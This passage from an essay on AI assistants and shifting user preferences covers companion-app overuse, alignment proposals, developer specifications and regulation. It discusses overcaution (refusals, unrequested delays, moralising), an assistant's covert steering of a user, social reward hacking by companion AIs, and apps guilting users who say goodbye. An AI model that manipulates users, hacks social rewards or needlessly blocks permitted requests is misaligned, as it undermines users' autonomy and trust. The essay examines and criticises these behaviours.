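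Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when a person's existing preferences reflect something like addiction. They propose further constraints, but some of these would favour the converted Mira. One requires that, at the end of the period, the person doesn't regret what happened. If the assistant does nothing, the converted Mira will be the one who answers, so this constraint has the same weakness as final reward. Another limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper commitments. This favours the converted Mira over the unwilling one because she has resolved that conflict in the app's favour.

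Two of their constraints are more promising. The first is that an AI shouldn't make people's factual errors worse, and may help correct them where there is reliable evidence. The assistant could therefore tell Mira that the companion doesn't miss her. The second is that when an AI is unsure what someone really wants, it should protect their ability to choose differently later. That gives an assistant a reason to renew a subscription by the month instead of the year, whichever Mira turns out to be right. Kanwal and Tran call all this a sketch, and they haven't set the thresholds or tested the constraints on people.

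*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how strongly aligned AI systems interact with social networks and a changing environment, across a population rather than for one user. Including other people would further complicate Mira's baseline, because those she might otherwise spend her evenings with have their own feeds.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give up on matching preferences as the general goal, partly because it is unclear what matching means once a person's preferences change. They propose that a general-purpose assistant instead meet standards for a good assistant, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. A designer would then not have to choose one version of Mira to judge everything, but the negotiators would still have to decide what a good assistant does for someone who asked for help last winter and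 doesn't want it now. That might be easier than choosing a formula because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people generally help others acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

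## What should an assistant do about an amplified preference?

Mira has asked her assistant to clear her evenings for a month and renew the companion subscription. The assistant can do more than obey or refuse. The table lists seven responses, from least to most intrusive, with a judgement on each for the three versions of Mira.

| Response | Unwilling Mira | Willing Mira | Converted Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
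| Comply | Only after asking which wish to act on | Yes | Yes, after one question |
| Comply and inform | Not enough alone | Yes, with facts that affect the request | Yes, with a reminder of last winter |
| Ask at a calm moment | Yes | No need | Once |
| Hold her to earlier limits | Yes, if she still wants them on reflection | She set none | Only briefly, on terms she agreed to |
| Add delay | If she agrees | No | Offer it |
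| Decline | No | No | No |
| Steer covertly | No | No | No |

### Comply, inform or ask

An assistant has good reasons to simply comply. Mira's evenings are hers, the subscription is cheap, and she knows things about her life that her calendar doesn't show. If complying turns out to be a mistake, she can change her plans any day of the month. These reasons are enough to justify complying with the willing Mira. But the unwilling Mira has expressed two conflicting wishes, so an assistant that silently acted on the latest one would be choosing between them for her.

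Clearing her evenings may also have consequences she hasn't considered, such as cancelling a dinner on the 14th and missing choir practice four times. A human secretary would mention these before cancelling anything, and the assistant should too, whichever Mira it works for.

The assistant should be more careful when discussing how the companion works. It could correct Mira if she thinks the companion misses her, but explaining engagement training at every renewal would be campaigning. Even one true fact can be one-sided, so an assistant that tells her the maker profits from the time she spends with the companion should be just as ready to tell her that four weeks of short daily conversations with a warm chatbot did people no measurable harm. Then it should answer her questions and drop the subject.

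The assistant can also wait for a calmer moment and ask whether the person still wants what they requested. People's choices shift with hunger and mood, and someone who types a request at midnight with the app still open may not want the same thing the next morning. But whoever picks the moment partly determines the answer. A company could test which hour makes users most likely to cut down on a rival's app, and call that hour calm. It would be better to let Mira choose the time.

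At that time, the assistant could remind the unwilling Mira that she wanted to cut down, and offer to keep two evenings a week free for something else. It could tell the converted Mira what she said last winter and ask what has changed. If she has an answer, or just repeats the request, it should do as she asks. It has no earlier statement to raise with the willing Mira, and a contented adult might well resent being asked about her hobbies every month.

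### Limits set by an earlier self

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto their rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The order is easy to defend because he knew what would change his mind and roughly how long the change would last, and he would agree with the order again once the ship had passed.

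The unwilling Mira is in much the same position if she sets a limit on Sunday, fights it on Wednesday night and is glad of it on Thursday. An assistant that keeps to the limit serves a wish she holds before and after Wednesday night. In the experiment on overuse, most people who were offered self-set limits used them, so many users seem to want this sort of help.

Hardly any of this is true of the converted Mira. She asked for help last winter, but she never told the assistant to ignore her if she changed her mind. Her new view has no obvious end point, and she may never thank the assistant for resisting it. She may also have learned something. Suppose she was afraid of losing her friends, but kept them all and met two more people through the feed. She didn't know last winter that this would happen, and her earlier preference doesn't have more authority than her current one just because it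 came first.

Some people with bipolar disorder sign instructions of this kind for their doctors, asking for treatment in a later episode even if they refuse it at the time. But a doctor can assess whether a patient has lost the capacity to decide. Nothing about the converted Mira suggests that she has lost it, and her assistant couldn't competently judge that anyway.

A rough calculation shows why a short wait is easier to justify than a long limit. Suppose she set a limit of one hour a night and now wants it lifted so she can spend four. Let p be the chance that she changed her mind for good reasons. Each night, the limit takes away three hours she rightly wants if she did, and saves her three hours if she didn't. Over a 30-night month, keeping the limit does more good than harm only if 90(1 − p) > 90p, which means p must be below 0.5.

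A seven-night wait costs her 21 hours if her reasons are good. If they aren't, it saves 21 hours and also gives her some chance, q, of reconsidering and saving the other 69. The wait is worthwhile if:

(1 − p)(21 + 69q) > 21p

With p at 0.6 and q at 0.3, the expected saving is about 16.7 hours and the expected loss is 12.6. At the same p, the month-long limit would save 36 hours and lose 54. These numbers are invented, and the calculation doesn't count overruling Mira as a harm in itself. The assistant also has no good way to estimate p. So it should make Mira wait only if she agreed to the wait when she set the limit, and also agreed to a date on which the limit would lapse unless she renewed it.

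The assistant has little power to hold her to anything. She can edit her own calendar and pay for her own subscription, unless she has handed over a password. If the assistant enforces a limit she no longer believes in, she may only learn to bypass the assistant.

### Delay, refusal and hidden steering

A delay leaves the decision with Mira and only requires her to keep wanting the thing for a while. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) discusses "friction by design", meaning barriers that discourage people from turning to an AI for help, so that they keep their own skills. For Mira, friction might be an hour's wait before the assistant lifts a limit.

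But a wait she never asked for is a small penalty for making a choice that somebody else disapproves of. Subscription companies do the same thing when they make cancelling slow, and few customers would believe that the company only wanted them to be sure. One check is whether the assistant would impose the same wait if she asked to cancel the companion. If it wouldn't, the delay favours one choice, and the assistant needs her consent to impose it.

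An assistant could openly decline to help, as people can when they think something is harmful. But here it would be refusing to edit a calendar and make a small payment, both of which Mira can do herself in a minute. The refusal wouldn't protect her, and she would mainly learn that the assistant disapproves. The answer could change if she were paying with the rent money. It would also change if she were 14 and awake until four every morning, since adults may set limits for children that they may not set for each other.

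The argument for covert steering is better than people tend to admit. The feed already influences Mira without explanation, and she might be happier if her assistant quietly pushed back. It could describe choir practice warmly, skip the renewal, and put friends' invitations at the top of her messages. This would spare her a lecture, and if it worked, she might never regret it.

She also couldn't object to it, correct it or learn that it had misjudged her. By Colburn's test, the hidden influence would threaten her autonomy as much as the app does. If she found out, she would have reason to doubt every appointment the assistant had moved. The influence also might not work, since covert arguments moved people's political opinions far less than one open conversation did. The unwilling Mira can still authorise something similar by telling the assistant to bury the app's notifications and not mention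 it each time. She would then have chosen the influence herself and could call it off.

### Where the alignment proposals disagree

Researchers have made several proposals for how AI systems should handle changes in their users' preferences. An assistant could help the unwilling Mira cut down under any of them. The proposals differ on how much it may do without being asked, and on what it should do for the converted Mira.

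Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, give the assistant the most active role. The group, which includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They say an assistant with a long memory could put a user's lasting projects ahead of her impulsive requests, and could sometimes resist a short-term preference that conflicts with her stated long-term goals. They compare this to consulting a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but lets the client make the final choice.

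To avoid paternalism, they rely on consent. People should be able to choose either a system that just follows instructions or one that supports their long-term development. They contrast this "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines the user's goals. The willing Mira could therefore opt out. The converted Mira stated one long-term goal last winter and states another now, and consent doesn't determine which should be given priority in the memory. She could also withdraw her consent to guidance, perhaps because of the same months on the app that changed her goal.

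Kirk and colleagues are more cautious about an assistant acting without being asked. They describe a dilemma between a person's present and future selves, and suggest that an assistant could offer evidence and rational persuasion "if this is sought by the user". The unwilling Mira has sought it, but the willing Mira hasn't. Kirk and colleagues also want systems to help people notice patterns in their relationships with AI that they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". That would let the assistant point out a pattern to the willing Mira and then accept her answer. The converted Mira already knows the pattern well and endorses it, so the assistant would have little left to do.

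They also warn of social reward hacking, a danger that applies to the assistant as much as to the companion. An AI system does this when it uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a charming assistant that persuaded Mira to give up her companion might take its place.

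Kanwal and Tran propose limits on influence that tend to favour the converted Mira's present view, and they would also let an AI system support commitment mechanisms that keep a person's everyday choices in line with their deeper commitments. Their model separates what the system does from how its designers have it present information and ask questions, so somebody is responsible for how the wording of the assistant's question influences Mira. They would require more safeguards for greater influence, so an assistant that only edits her calendar would need fewer than one that talks to her every day.

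In *Full-Stack Alignment*, by contrast, the assistant's first job is to find out what Mira cares about. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that an assistant that maximises expressed wants will reinforce impulses its user later rejects, while one that guesses at her "true" values may read its own ideas into her behaviour. They propose "thick models of value", which record in a structured form what a person cares about and why, so that an addiction or a passing fad can be told apart from a value. One version represents a value as the things a person attends to for their own sake when making a meaningful choice.

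If the assistant asks Mira what makes a good evening, she might say that she likes it when someone remembers what she told them yesterday. Her companion app does that, and so would a friend on the phone. The assistant could then clear four evenings for the companion and suggest the friend for the fifth, without having decided that the app is bad for her. It might also discover that the converted Mira has the same values as before and has only changed her view of where to find what she values.

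In one test of this approach, an AI system interviewed Americans about the values ChatGPT should follow on divisive questions, such as how to support a Christian girl considering an abortion. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That is encouraging for public questions, but the study didn't test choices about people's own lives, such as how to spend their evenings. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical". They say they don't want to impose one vision of flourishing, yet they describe relationships with AI companions as less meaningful than human connection, a judgment in which the willing Mira might want a say.

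Tan and colleagues would replace preferences with agreed standards for an assistant's role. Under their suggested standards, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice rather than trying to optimise her life. When her values conflict with an immediate request, it puts her values first. It also lets those values change through exploration, reflection, choice "or even drift", without manipulating or restricting them.

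This gives the clearest guidance for most of Mira's requests. The unwilling Mira's wish to cut down can outrank her request, and the assistant should give the willing Mira the evenings she asks for. If the converted Mira's preferences have drifted, the assistant should accept the change. But Tan and colleagues point out that preferences can adapt to addictive environments without becoming better informed. They leave society to decide which changes an assistant should accept, and the makers of Mira's apps might take part in that decision.

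### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Some developers have published their own standards. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its chatbot, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under the current version, from January 2026, Claude should weigh a person's immediate request against her deeper goals and long-term well-being, while respecting her right to decide matters within her own life.

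The passage on reliance addresses a problem close to Mira's. Claude shouldn't encourage excessive engagement or reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's interest, but reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

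Askell and Carlsmith are nearly as worried about the opposite fault. They don't want Claude to moralise, pile on warnings or treat people as unable to make informed decisions. If it declines part of a task, it should say so, though it needn't give its reasons. It mustn't secretly do worse work, which rules out deliberately letting the renewal lapse. An assistant that followed these rules would probably renew the willing Mira's subscription without comment and remind the unwilling Mira of her aim. The converted Mira would pass the test of endorsement on reflection for the same reason she passes Frankfurt's.

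OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a public, formal framework for how its models should behave. Since October 2025 the Spec has included a section on real-world ties, under which ChatGPT should support people's connections with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. OpenAI has also added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. The reminders add very little friction, and they apply to everyone, including users who have good reason to carry on.

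These rules mostly limit what a chatbot may do to keep its own users. Mira's assistant could follow all of them and still be too eager to free her from a rival's app.

Whether models comply is harder to establish. Anthropic admits that Claude's outputs may not always follow the constitution. OpenAI has begun gathering difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each principle in the Model Spec. In the most relevant published result, Sharma and colleagues studied earlier Claude models and found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reduce disempowering ones.

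A useful test would also have to last longer than one exchange. Laukkonen and colleagues complain that current measures of flourishing mostly score the answer to a single question, which can't show whether an AI helps people grow or makes them dependent. Researchers could simulate a month with each version of Mira and count how often the assistant reminds her, warns her or refuses. If it treated the willing and unwilling versions alike, it would be ignoring what she had said. A low score with the converted version would be harder to interpret, since people disagree about the right answer.

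### Changing the app instead

An assistant that helps one user at a time doesn't change the amplifying system itself, but with Mira's permission it could at least switch off autoplay, notifications and, where the company allows it, personalisation. In the Douyin experiment, turning off personalisation reduced later use more than staying off the app did. The willing Mira would probably refuse, because a less tailored feed is less fun.

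Edelman and colleagues propose changing what the company is paid for. An AI intermediary would negotiate on behalf of thousands of customers and pay suppliers according to how much they contribute to those customers' lives, as judged by the customers' own values. A companion app would then earn nothing extra for keeping Mira up late. Together, the customers would also have bargaining power that none of them has alone.

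The weak point is the measurement. If the intermediary asks Mira how well the app serves her, the company will earn more from her once she is converted than while she is unwilling. That would give the company a new reason to change her mind about her evenings, and a model trained on those payments could learn to do so. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that measures of flourishing need to resist manipulation, and they list how to build such measures as an open question. They also mention taxing economic activity that harms people, but a tax office would have the same measurement problem.

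Governments have started with simpler rules. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind people at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar provisions on suicide. It also requires apps to remind users every three hours to take a break, but only users the company knows are minors. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using an app.

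These rules would barely affect Mira. As an adult in California, she would get no break reminders. In New York, she would get a reminder at most once an evening that her companion is software, which she already knows. Knowing this didn't keep other users from grieving for their chatbots. The provisions on suicide could matter far more, but they address a crisis rather than a want that grows a little every week.

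China's internet regulator proposed going further in draft rules of December 2025, which would have required companies to send people a reminder after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of dependence and let users leave without obstruction. The rules would also have barred companies from designing services to replace social contact or make people dependent. The rule on leaving addresses a tactic used by several companion apps, which responded to goodbyes by trying to make users feel guilty or asking more questions. Watching for dependence is riskier, because companies would have to monitor people's feelings closely and could use the same data to keep them talking.

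The European Union has concentrated on feeds. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and suggested stronger screen-time breaks, including at night. TikTok said it would contest the finding. Such rules target the feed's design, so they don't require anyone to judge Mira's preferences. They also affect the willing user, who loses some videos she would have been glad to see.

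In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Her lawyers attacked features such as endless scrolling instead of particular posts, because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. The same month, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case about whether it had misled the public about children's safety.

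A verdict about one person is weak evidence about the average user, for whom the measured harms are small. But the prospect of damages gives companies a reason to worry about the minority who are badly affected. Liability works only if somebody objects enough to sue, as the unwilling Mira might one day. The converted Mira has no complaint to bring, so liability gives a company no reason to avoid changing its users' minds about what they want.

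A different objection applies to outright bans, which is that lonely people value their AI companions. Kirk and colleagues cite users who say that a companion eased their loneliness, and research suggesting that the support people feel they get may help some of them through suicidal thoughts. In the trials, companions gave brief comfort and little lasting benefit, but that comfort still matters to a person who has no one else to talk to.

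Banning particular tactics harms such users less. Hardly anyone would miss a companion's attempts to make them feel guilty for going to bed. Limiting warmth would hurt them more, because warmth is much of what people come for. How a rule takes effect also matters. Kirk and colleagues describe heartbreak among companion users when a company changed its policy on sexual content, and grief when services shut down. A regulator that wants an app changed could require notice and a gradual transition, so that people like Mira don't suddenly find their companion unrecognizable.
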